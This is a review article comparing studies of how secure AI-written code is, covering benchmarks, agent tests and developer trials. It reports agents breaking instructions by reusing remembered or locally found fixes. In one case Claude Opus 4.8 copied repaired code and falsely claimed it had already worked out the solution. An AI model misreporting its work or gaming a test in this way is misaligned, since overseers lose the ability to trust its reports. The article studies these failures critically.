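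One result fits less well with the idea that models take the shortest path. When a program unpacks an archive, a malicious file name can place a file outside the intended folder (CWE-22, path traversal). The C and C++ prompts contain an unpacking example that does not check for this, and the models copied it. In Python, they called a ready-made function without its optional filter. The Go prompt offers neither an example to copy nor a ready-made function, and there the models mostly wrote the check themselves, although omitting it would have been less work. They evidently know how to write the check, but a convenient insecure alternative seems to stop them from doing so.

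This is a good explanation, but Santos de Moura and colleagues based it on reading the generated programs. They did not test it directly by changing the import in the YAML prompt and running the task again. Because the prompt contains the unsafe import, the 80% rate also partly reflects the benchmark's design. Real projects contain unsafe imports too, so the task is realistic, but the rate would probably be lower in a project that already used the safe function. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore advise developers to put secure functions in the model's context, and library maintainers to make the secure call the default.

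### An earlier study with a gloomier title

The study follows and partly corrects *Smarter, but Not Safer* (2026), by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues. They tested four versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama on the same benchmark. They collected 10 programs per task from each version, 14,280 in total, and reported results for *k* = 10.

| Newest version tested | Works and is secure | Remaining gap |
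|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.5% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 17.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | about 64% | 25.2% |

Cannavale and colleagues describe the improvement in GPT and Claude as marginal, with the gap shrinking by about 0.05, but that figure fits the first upgrade in each family better than the whole period. In their own statistical model, the gap narrowed by 0.216 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, and by 0.129 between Claude 3.5 and 4.5 Sonnet. Llama's gap did not change significantly. They ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, so its improvement is further evidence that models can become safer without reasoning when they answer.

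In both studies, no model family has closed the gap, and log injection and response splitting remain almost universal. Both studies also found that newer proprietary models write code that reads past the end of allocated memory, which their predecessors did not. Cannavale and colleagues found that the rate of this flaw rose from zero in early GPT and Claude models to 100% in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attribute the rise to newer models attempting sophisticated optimisations in C and C++, where older ones wrote conservative code.

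The two studies disagree about open-weight models. Cannavale and colleagues, whose only open-weight family was Llama, found that proprietary models improved and open-weight ones did not. Santos de Moura and colleagues found significant improvement in all five of their open-weight families, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a proprietary model, had a gap about as wide as Llama 4 Scout's. One family was evidently too few to generalize about open-weight models. Signature checking was the only weakness on which the proprietary families clearly improved and the open-weight ones did not.

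The two studies also differ on programming languages, but here both can be right. Cannavale and colleagues averaged over all weaknesses and found that the gap developed similarly in each language. Santos de Moura and colleagues examined each weakness separately and found the large differences between languages in YAML and signature checking. Some of these differences cancel out in an average.

### Veracode's series

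Veracode has published a series of tests since July 2025. It sells code-scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI-written code needs scanning. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method, which uses 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses (SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection). The model completes a function from a comment that does not mention security, and Veracode's own static analysis tool searches the result for flaws. Veracode also reports whether the code is syntactically valid, but valid code can still do the wrong thing, so its scores are not comparable with func-sec@k.

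The average hardly moved for a year. It was 55% in the first report, about the same in spring 2026, and 56% in the summer, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Meanwhile, the share of syntactically valid code approached 100%. On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62% and called it the first meaningful gain in the series. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score at 73%.

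The October results give the share of answers that were secure. The breakdown by weakness shows much less progress than the headline figure, according to *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026).

| Weakness | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
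| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

The October figures for the four weaknesses average 50.4%, only about one point more than in the summer, whereas the 18 individual model scores average 62.1%. Vonk wonders whether the gap arises because Veracode used different numbers of tasks per weakness. That cannot be the reason if Veracode kept its spring design of 20 tasks for each. More likely, the breakdown by weakness covers a different set of models from the leaderboard. The summer report has a similar discrepancy, since it puts large models at 53% and medium and small ones at 51%, and no mixture of those groups can produce its average of 56%.

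Veracode also changed the set of models between the two reports. It tested 11 in the summer, and six of them scored between 50% and 53%. In October it tested 18, so part of the six-point rise may come from the change in models.

The record is also a smaller improvement than it seems. Veracode's announcement gives the previous high as 68%, scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the summer, but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5. The best score has therefore risen by one point in a year, which is less than the 1.25 points that a single task out of 80 is worth.

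The flat average concealed large gains by individual companies. OpenAI's came in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 70%, compared with 59% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's came later. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 62% in the summer. Opus 5.5 scored 73% in October, a gain of 11 points, or about nine more tasks.

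A model's overall score can also rise while its results in some parts of the test get worse. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% overall in an August test, two points more than GPT-5.5. The Python score rose from 70% to 85%, or about three tasks out of 20, and the JavaScript score did not change. The Python gain alone would have raised the total by almost four points, so the combined result for C# and Java must have fallen slightly. Java has the lowest scores throughout the series, at 29% in the spring and 31% in October. Veracode suspects this is because models have learned from large amounts of old Java code, but has not tested the explanation.

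Veracode's explanation for the persistence of log injection is less convincing. It argues that models recognise familiar insecure patterns but cannot trace user input through a large application to the point where it becomes dangerous. That is difficult in large applications, but the tests do not involve one. In CWEval, the message is an input to the same function that logs it, and the models still leave the line breaks in. Whether a convenient secure option exists explains the pattern in Veracode's results at least as well. Database libraries have a standard way to keep user input separate from a command, and models mostly use it. As Vonk points out, there is no equally standard function for making a log message safe.

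### Kabanov's study

The widest gap in recent tests between working code and secure code comes from a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that Kabanov gave 200 tasks to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. Between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation of models. Only 24% to 36% of the four models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task targeted.

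Some tasks came from CyberSecEval, which tests short pieces of code, and others from SusVibes, which has the model work in an existing project with a history of real vulnerabilities. Lagonsin's article does not say whether these percentages cover both benchmarks or just one, so it is unclear how far they apply to single functions.

The model that was best at programming was not the most secure, and on one of the benchmarks the model with the most correct answers ranked last for security. Peng and colleagues had found a milder case on CWEval, where Llama 3.1 70B solved more tasks than Claude 3.5 Haiku at *k* = 10 but fewer of them securely.

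Kabanov found that models could often name the right defence when asked directly. In several cases that Kabanov checked by hand, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then left it out of the code. This suggests that ignorance is often not the problem, but it does not completely rule out a lack of ability, since naming a defence is easier than fitting it correctly into an unfamiliar project.

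Prompting for specific security steps helped more than a general reminder. On the tasks set in existing projects, telling the model to follow good security practice improved results by 1 to 8 percentage points. Asking for more reasoning did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Requiring the model to list possible attacks before writing code raised the share of working, secure answers to between 43% and 49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. The models could therefore write secure solutions to many tasks they had previously failed, although the additional steps used four to five times as much computation as writing the code alone.

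### Why one series looks flat and another improves

The choice of tasks explains much of the difference between these results. A quarter of Veracode's tasks concern log injection, so a model that never prevents it can score at most 75%. The current leaders score 73%. In CWEval, log injection is one of 31 weaknesses, so progress on the others has much more influence on the score.

The same model can score very differently on different tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working, secure code in about 66% of its attempts at CWEval, but no model in Kabanov's study exceeded 36% without extra help. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided cross-site scripting in all its working CWEval programs but in only 60% of Veracode's tasks. The tests differ in languages, task details and detection method. CWEval attacks the running program, while Veracode scans the source code. An overall percentage from any of these studies is therefore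 a poor predictor of how often a model will write insecure code in somebody's own project.

Veracode's average also differs from a comparison within one family because it covers a changing selection of models, in which a new but mediocre model can cancel out a large improvement in another. Santos de Moura and colleagues compare each model with its own predecessors, so results from other families cannot hide an improvement. Where the two sets of results can be compared directly, they are more similar than their headlines suggest. Both show OpenAI's models improving sharply by GPT-5 and then changing little up to GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither shows lasting progress on log injection.

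## Tests of coding agents on applications and repositories

Unlike a model completing a single function, an agent working on a larger task has to find the relevant files, work out how its code will fit into the project and recognise where an attacker could get in. The request it works from usually describes only the feature.

Vero, Mündler and colleagues took an early step towards larger tasks in 2025 with *BaxBench*, a benchmark in which models write 392 web applications. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced a working application in 62% of cases. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working applications. Lunghi and colleagues measured a share of 41% for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash in 2026, which may reflect some progress but describes only one model.

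BaxBench tests applications written from scratch, but professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing software. Later benchmarks therefore have agents add a feature to a real project.

### How SusVibes reuses old vulnerabilities

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes benchmark from the histories of open-source Python projects. Such projects store every change as a separate commit, so anyone can restore the code to an earlier state. They made each task as follows:

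1. They picked a commit in which programmers had fixed a known vulnerability, and went back to the version just before it, which still had the flaw.
2. An AI agent deleted the flawed code together with the feature around it.
3. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature, under instructions not to mention security or explain how to build it.
4. A further agent compared the request with the repaired feature, line by line. If the repaired code did anything that the request could not justify, the process began again with a larger deletion.
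5. They ran two sets of tests, one for function and one for security, on three versions of the project. The version with the feature missing had to fail both sets. The old version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both.

The security tests came from the commits that fixed the flaws. Some of these tests accepted only the project's own repair, so human reviewers revised them to accept any secure solution and dropped the tasks they could not correct. This left 186 of 200 tasks, from a starting pool of more than 20,000 fixes. The projects average 236,000 lines of code. The reference solutions change 175 lines on average, compared with about 10 in CWEval.

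In one task, the agent has to write the function that checks a visitor's password against the stored one in Django, a popular framework for building websites. This check takes a noticeable amount of time. Some accounts have no usable password, and for these the secure version performs a dummy check so that the reply takes equally long. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, wrote a version that refuses these visitors immediately. It refuses everyone it should, so it passes the functional tests. But it replies measurably faster for these accounts than for usernames that do not exist, so an attacker who times the replies can find out which usernames are real.

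An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to files and commands. Zhao and colleagues tried four models in three harnesses. SWE-agent with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most tasks, 57.0%, but its solutions both worked and passed the security tests on only 11.8% of tasks. So 79.3% of its working solutions failed the security tests. The instructions included a light general reminder to consider security, so a user who doesn't mention security might get worse results.

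Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved about twice as many tasks in SWE-agent as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhao and colleagues also compared security on the tasks that all four models had solved. Averaged over the harnesses, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The researchers conclude that training for reasoning improves function much more than security. However, the comparison covers few tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 in any harness. Gemini 3 Pro was also the more secure of the two in SWE-agent.

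### Current scores on SusVibes

Newer models write working code far more often than older ones. Le and colleagues ran four newer models in SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode. The table shows the averages before any security repair.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.1% | 12.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% | 19.0% | 70% |
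| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 20.3% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% | 20.8% | 75% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 25 percentage points more tasks than the best agent in the original study, yet three quarters of its working solutions are still insecure. The harness also matters more for function than for security. GPT-5.4 solved 54.3% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 93.0% in OpenCode, but the insecure share of its working solutions was 67% in one and 69% in the other. (OpenCode had an hour per task and SWE-agent half an hour, which could explain part of the difference in function.)

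Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, runs a public leaderboard on the older set of 200 tasks. In June 2026, the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed 21 combinations of harness and model. The most secure was Cursor with GPT-5.5, where 84.9% of solutions worked and 24.0% were also secure. For Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor, the figures were 75.4% and 20.7%. A blog post by Hyrax (2026) reports 59.8% and 19.0% for the later Claude Fable 5. According to Endor Labs' *Agent Security League*, scores vary by two or three points from run to run, so the order of the top few places means little.

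*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes corrections that are included in these figures. Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor first appeared to set a record of 24.7%, but that score was inflated partly because the scoring rule allows a set number of failed tests per task. On one task from the image library Pillow, the rule allowed three failures and the agent's code had two, so it passed even though one of the failures was the security test.

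A larger problem was that agents broke the instructions by using existing fixes instead of working out their own. Compagna counts 182 confirmed cases. In 137 of them, the model apparently remembered the project's fix from its training data. Some solutions reproduced long comments word for word or cited CVE numbers that the request had not mentioned. In six cases, the agent found a repaired copy of the software on the test machine. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 copied the repaired code character for character and wrote that this code confirmed a solution it had already worked out, although the record of its work contains no earlier draft.

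A fix from memory protects users as well as any other, so this is a problem for the benchmark rather than for the software.

### Tasks where somebody has already made a mistake

Every SusVibes task is based on a feature that a programmer once wrote insecurely and for which the project later published a fix and a test. The benchmark leaves out features that programmers wrote safely the first time, so its scores, such as an insecure share of 75%, do not describe ordinary work.

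If one feature in fifty contained such a trap, and an agent fell into three quarters of them but made no other mistakes, 1.5% of its features would be vulnerable. Nobody knows the actual proportion of traps, and an agent will also make mistakes on features that people found easy. SusVibes cannot detect those mistakes because it includes no such features, and it checks each task only for the historical flaw. The rate of vulnerable features in everyday work could therefore be far below 75%, but it cannot be calculated from the benchmark.

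The selection distorts comparisons between agents less, since all of them face the same security pitfalls. Even a low overall rate of vulnerabilities would matter if agents wrote a large share of the world's software.

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) object to another feature of the design, which is that it starts from the version of the project just before a flaw was repaired. A flaw may go unrepaired for years, so that version can differ greatly from the one in which the mistake was made. They instead restore the project to the moment before a person introduced the flaw, and give the agent the task that person was working on.

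Projects rarely record when a flaw first appeared, so Chen and colleagues used static analysis to search for commits likely to have introduced it. They then ran a program that triggers the flaw. The program had to succeed on the suspected commit and fail on both the version before it and the repaired version. Only 254 of 4,993 vulnerabilities met these conditions, and further checks reduced the benchmark to 105 tasks, all involving memory errors in C and C++ projects.

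The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code on 46.7% of the tasks and working, secure code on 23.8%. About half of its working solutions therefore failed on security, a smaller share than on SusVibes. Some of these failures may not be real flaws, because a solution also failed if Semgrep raised a new warning about it. Chen and colleagues read 120 programs with such warnings and found that the warnings were false alarms in about half. The agents repeated the original flaw in about 10% of attempts at tasks involving heap overflows, compared with 33% where the danger was copying data without checking its size. The models in the study date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

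### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It covers 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages, with three tasks for each, or 450 in total. The agent has to write missing functions, whole missing files, or a large part of the project's source code, which average 155, 1,782 and 4,120 lines respectively. The specifications describe only what the software should do. Most of the vulnerabilities come from CVE-Factory, a public collection, and security experts built another 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code.

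CVE-Factory already had security tests, but the experts found many of them unfit for grading. Some searched the source file for a keyword or the text of an error message, others checked that a package appeared in a list, and some never loaded the project. An agent could have passed such a test by mentioning the repair in a comment without fixing the flaw, for example by adding `# remove line breaks` to the insecure function in the log injection example.

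The experts, working with an AI agent, therefore rewrote both the functional and the security tests to act on the running program from outside, as a user or attacker would. Wu and colleagues then checked the new tests by pasting every line of the real fix into each vulnerable program as a comment, which changed the text but not the behaviour. Any security test that the still-vulnerable program passed was unsuitable. They also removed the project's history and any installed copies of it, and cut off network access, so that agents could not obtain existing fixes in the ways they had on SusVibes.

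| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex harness and the other models ran in Claude Code. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications, but it came third. The selection effect is even stronger here than in SusVibes, because Wu and colleagues ranked the public vulnerabilities by the size of the fix and of the project, and favoured the hardest. A score of 25% is therefore not evidence that agents have failed to improve since the earlier studies.

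The last column shows how unreliable a single success is. Claude Fable 5 avoided the flaw at one or more sizes in 57 of the 150 cases, but at all three sizes in only 18. An agent that avoids a flaw once may still introduce it when the request covers more or less of the surrounding code.

Code written for larger tasks was not consistently less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 20.0% when it filled in functions to 30.7% when it rebuilt much of the source code. The scores of Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell, although Wu and colleagues write that security holds steady or rises with size for every model. Those three models also produced less working code on the larger tasks, and among solutions that worked, the secure share stayed about the same or rose for all six models. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap tends to follow the surrounding design, including its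 insecure parts, whereas an agent writing the whole module can choose a safer design.

Zhao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working, secure code for 15.4% of the SusVibes tasks that involved one file and 3.0% of those that involved more than two files. However, 3.0% is one task out of 33, and the tasks with more files concerned different features. Wu and colleagues' results are better evidence because they used the same vulnerabilities at each size.

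### Careful code and missing rules

In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents did best on tasks where ordinary careful programming also prevents the attack. Of all six models' attempts at memory safety tasks, 34.3% produced code that worked and was secure. One of these tasks involved following a list of references between images, and the flaw appeared when the list was empty. Five of the six models handled an empty list properly, as a careful programmer would even without considering attacks.

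Scores were close to zero where the program needed a rule that nobody had stated. Agents succeeded in 2.4% of attempts on server-side request forgery and 0.7% on tasks where the program could reveal information it should withhold. One such task comes from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, which can install a model from an address supplied by the user. If the address points to a file, the server reads that file from its own disk. All six agents let it read any file, so a user could request `file:///etc/passwd` and receive a list of the server's accounts. The real fix checks that the file is inside the models folder.

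Writing this check is easy, but an agent first has to realise that the server should refuse some files. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that every model family had become better at preventing server-side request forgery in single functions, which makes it less likely that the agents were unable to write the protection. Yet when Wu and colleagues reminded agents to write secure code, scores on these two weaknesses stayed near the bottom, although the reminder helped with many others. The obstacle for this kind of flaw seems to be working out how somebody might misuse the finished program. Wu and colleagues suspect that training agents mainly to pass tests has contributed, but they did not train any models to test this.

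Their experts also read 20 failures from each model. Kimi K3 tended to treat the specification as a complete list of requirements and leave out any defence not listed there. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability.

### Whether working as an agent helps

In one task that Wu and colleagues describe, Kimi K3 rebuilt a Java service that imports settings from an archive of YAML files. It compiled the project, wrote its own tests, and fixed a bug that would have made a damaged archive count as a success. Its final code passed 33 of its own checks and all 14 hidden functional tests. But the code read the files with `new Yaml().load(text)`, which lets a file create objects of almost any kind, and all four hidden attacks succeeded. None of the 33 checks used a malicious file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe setting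 of the same library and passed all the functional and security tests.

Taking more steps did not generally make the code more secure. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score and took the fewest steps per task, while three models that took about twice as many steps wrote less secure code.

To isolate the effect of the harness, researchers must give the same task to a model that answers once and to an agent built on that model. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this comparison. Its benchmark has 307 short program descriptions, with no existing project and no fixed programming language. The table shows the share of programs that passed every functional and security test.

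| System | Python | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one answer | 14.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 24.3% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one answer | 10.2% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 4.9% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worse as an agent than when it answered once, in all three languages. The GPT results are harder to interpret because Patir and colleagues reported single answers from the older GPT-5 but not from GPT-5.4. With the same GPT model, Codex scored roughly two to three times as high as OpenHands in Python and JavaScript, so the harness can matter a great deal.

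The tasks are poorly suited to agents because they don't include an existing project. OpenHands started in an empty folder but spent more than half of its actions on steps such as listing folders and looking for project instructions. It had no existing tests to work from, so it wrote its own and stopped when they passed. Patir and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to tasks without an existing project.

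The low scores are partly due to guesswork about what the tests required. In 14 of the 15 functional failures that Patir and colleagues read, the program did the right computation but returned the answer in an unexpected form, which fits the problems Farinha found in this benchmark. The security failures look more like real mistakes. Nine of the ten programs that failed to control hostile input contained a check, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words, but it did not stop the attack.

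The evidence does not show that agents are generally safer or less safe than the same models answering once. A good harness can greatly increase the share of solutions that work, as OpenCode did for GPT-5.4 on SusVibes, which yields more secure solutions in total. But each working solution would still be about as likely to contain a vulnerability.

### What a human comparison would add

SusVibes includes only tasks in which the original programmers introduced a vulnerability, so their failure on every task doesn't show that agents do better than people. Other programmers given the same requests would presumably avoid some of the flaws, but the scores don't show how many.

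In a small comparison by Chen and colleagues, 4.9% of all the agents' attempts worked and avoided the original flaw but drew a new warning from Semgrep. The share fell to 2.6% when they disregarded warnings that the human programmer's version of the same change also caused. Because so many of the warnings were false alarms, this is weak evidence of whether the agents' code or the human code was safer.

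A proper comparison would give the same requests, tools and time to experienced programmers who did not know about the historical flaw. It would be especially informative for the 252 of 450 tasks that no model in Wu and colleagues' study solved securely. If most programmers realised that LocalAI must not read every file on the server, the agents would be missing something that people infer from the software's purpose. If the programmers missed it too, the request should have included that information. The comparison would also need features that the original programmers wrote safely, because only those could reveal flaws that agents introduce and people avoid.

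## Developer experiments and code in published software

Experiments with developers provide some of the missing comparison with code written without AI. Researchers give an AI assistant to some participants but not others, then compare the programs the two groups write. The results also reflect how participants handle suggestions, which they can reject, fix or accept unchecked. Studies of published software examine code that someone has already decided to keep.

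### Two experiments from 2022

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, up to two hours for a series of short programming tasks. Of these, 33 could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, an early code model that shares little except its name with today's Codex agent. The other 14 worked without an assistant. Both groups could search the web. The table shows how many in each group wrote a secure solution.

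| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

A fifth task, in C, showed no clear difference. In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only that the requested path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes this check, but the `..` leads out of the folder.

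Participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, on every task. In the folder task, those whose solutions were insecure trusted the assistant more than those whose solutions were secure (4.0 against 1.5 on the survey's scale). One participant added a missing import to the assistant's message-signing code, checked that it worked, and submitted it, although it was still insecure.

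The study by Perry and colleagues is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Its control group had 14 people, so one person's result changes a percentage by about seven points. When the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the assistant's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and none of the adjusted results for single tasks passed their corrected thresholds. One of the more striking differences is also uncertain. In the paper's text, the SQL injection rate is 36% with the assistant and 7% without it, but in the table the rate without it is 21%.

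Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller effect. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, and half of the students received suggestions from a smaller Codex model. Three researchers read every submission, which took 66 hours in total. For functions that compiled, the data supported the hypothesis that the assisted group had a rate of severe flaws per line at most 10% higher than the control group's (*p* = 0.04).

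In Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, code by students with an AI assistant had slightly fewer severe flaws per line than code by students without one. Within the assisted group, people wrote 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the model's suggestions were about as risky as the students' own lines. Later papers sometimes report that assistance caused 10% more flaws, as *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) does, but 10% was the increase the researchers had decided to tolerate.

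The results of the two experiments conflict less than their conclusions. Perry and colleagues found the clearest harm in Python and JavaScript, on tasks that required choosing a safe library or remembering to handle an unusual input. Their C task was inconclusive, as was the shopping-list task in the other experiment. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models far weaker than current assistants.

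### Trials with later assistants

The results of the largest newer trial point, if anything, in the opposite direction from those of Perry and colleagues. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired freelance developers to write a small Python web application with user accounts and a list of links for each user. They analysed 159 submissions, 53 each from a group using no AI, a group using the free version of Google's Gemini and a group using the paid version. They told all participants to pay attention to security. Two researchers checked each working program for five flaws.

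| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

On average, programs written without AI were free of 1.8 of the five flaws, compared with 2.1 for those written with free Gemini and 2.3 for those written with the paid version. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). Jost and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small benefit. The results are hard to reconcile with AI making the programs much less secure.

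Gemini seems to have helped most with passwords and database commands, for which Python has well-known secure functions. This fits the pattern in tests of models, which do best when a secure option is readily available. Almost nobody in any group prevented cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor did not intend.

More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but experience in security made no significant difference. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional engineers working with AI assistants and found no reliable difference between those who had learned to program before the assistants became common and those who had learned after. The sample is too small to settle the question, and when someone learned to program is not the same measure as years of experience.

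Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers attempt two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. The first task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the second was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages. The Gmail task was harder, and 20 of 22 developers completed it with Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

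No solution to either task was fully secure, although the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. On the connection task, no solution checked that the certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have impersonated that server. Because no solution was fully secure with or without Copilot, the trial could hardly show whether Copilot changes the chance of a secure result. The differences in individual mistakes with and without Copilot were small.

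Most developers in the trial failed to recognise that their code was insecure, whether or not they had used Copilot. After the connection task, one of the 22 developers who had used Copilot recognised this, compared with three of the 22 who had not. After the Gmail task, the numbers were two and five. Neither difference was statistically significant. Overconfidence is therefore not limited to people who use AI, even if Perry and colleagues were right that an assistant increases it.

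In both trials, participants asked for code and put it into a program themselves, whereas many developers now leave both steps to a coding agent. Results for Gemini's 2024 subscription and GPT-4o may be weak evidence about development with agents.

### Human and AI code side by side

Another approach is to scan large amounts of human-written and AI-generated code with the same tool. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took about 507,000 Python and Java functions from popular GitHub projects. They had three models from 2023 and 2024 write each function from its description, then ran Semgrep on the human and AI versions. The table shows the results for Python. Its last column is the total number of alerts divided by the total number of lines.

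| Author | Functions with an alert | Lines per function | Alerts per 1,000 functions | Alerts per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6% | 12.7 | 90 | 7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8.0% | 6.9 | 140 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 5.2 | 140 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 4.5 | 120 | 27 |

In Java the gap was wider. Semgrep flagged 3% of the human functions, 6% of Qwen's, 8% of ChatGPT's and almost 20% of DeepSeek's.

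The kinds of alert also differed. Half of the alerts for the human-written Python code concerned missing checks for unusual conditions, which are often harmless. ChatGPT's code drew 13,419 alerts for command injection, compared with 2,243 for the human code. Command injection lets an attacker make the program run commands on the computer.

The comparison favours people in one respect, because functions in popular projects may have gone through years of review and repair, while the models' answers were first drafts. Semgrep's alerts are also an unreliable guide to real vulnerabilities. The study is reasonable evidence that these older models' first drafts were riskier than the code in popular projects, but not that they were riskier than the first drafts of the programmers who wrote that code.

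In the Java results, Semgrep flagged passwords and keys written directly into the source code 784 times in human code, 901 times in Qwen's, 1,737 times in ChatGPT's and 5,199 times in DeepSeek's. A model writing an isolated function has no real password to include, so many of these are presumably placeholders, which become dangerous if someone replaces them with a real password and publishes the file. Developers also make this mistake without AI help. In the Gmail task of Mousavi and colleagues' trial, developers in both groups put the application's secret in the code or in an unencrypted file.

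*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison for current agents. The researchers collected almost 18,000 work sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had installed a logging tool. The tool records whether an agent or a person wrote each line, so the researchers did not have to guess. They ran Semgrep on each project before and after each change and counted the new alerts.

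Baumann and colleagues found about 3.8 times as many new Semgrep alerts per line in code that was at least 99% agent-written as in code that people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as in code that people and agents wrote together. These ratios imply that jointly written code had only about 1.2 times as many alerts per line as human code. People who write part of the code may read the rest more carefully, or they may give agents different kinds of work, such as new web applications, for which Semgrep has many rules. The developers had volunteered to publish their sessions, and about 69% of the data came from one agent, Claude Code.

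Other studies of code on GitHub did not include human-written code for comparison. Mousavi and colleagues cite work by Fu and colleagues, who found security weaknesses in about 30% of the snippets that three early assistants wrote for Python and JavaScript projects. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 files that developers had credited to AI tools, and a scanner found at least one weakness in 12.1% of them. Because one study counted snippets and the other counted files, the lower figure does not show an improvement.

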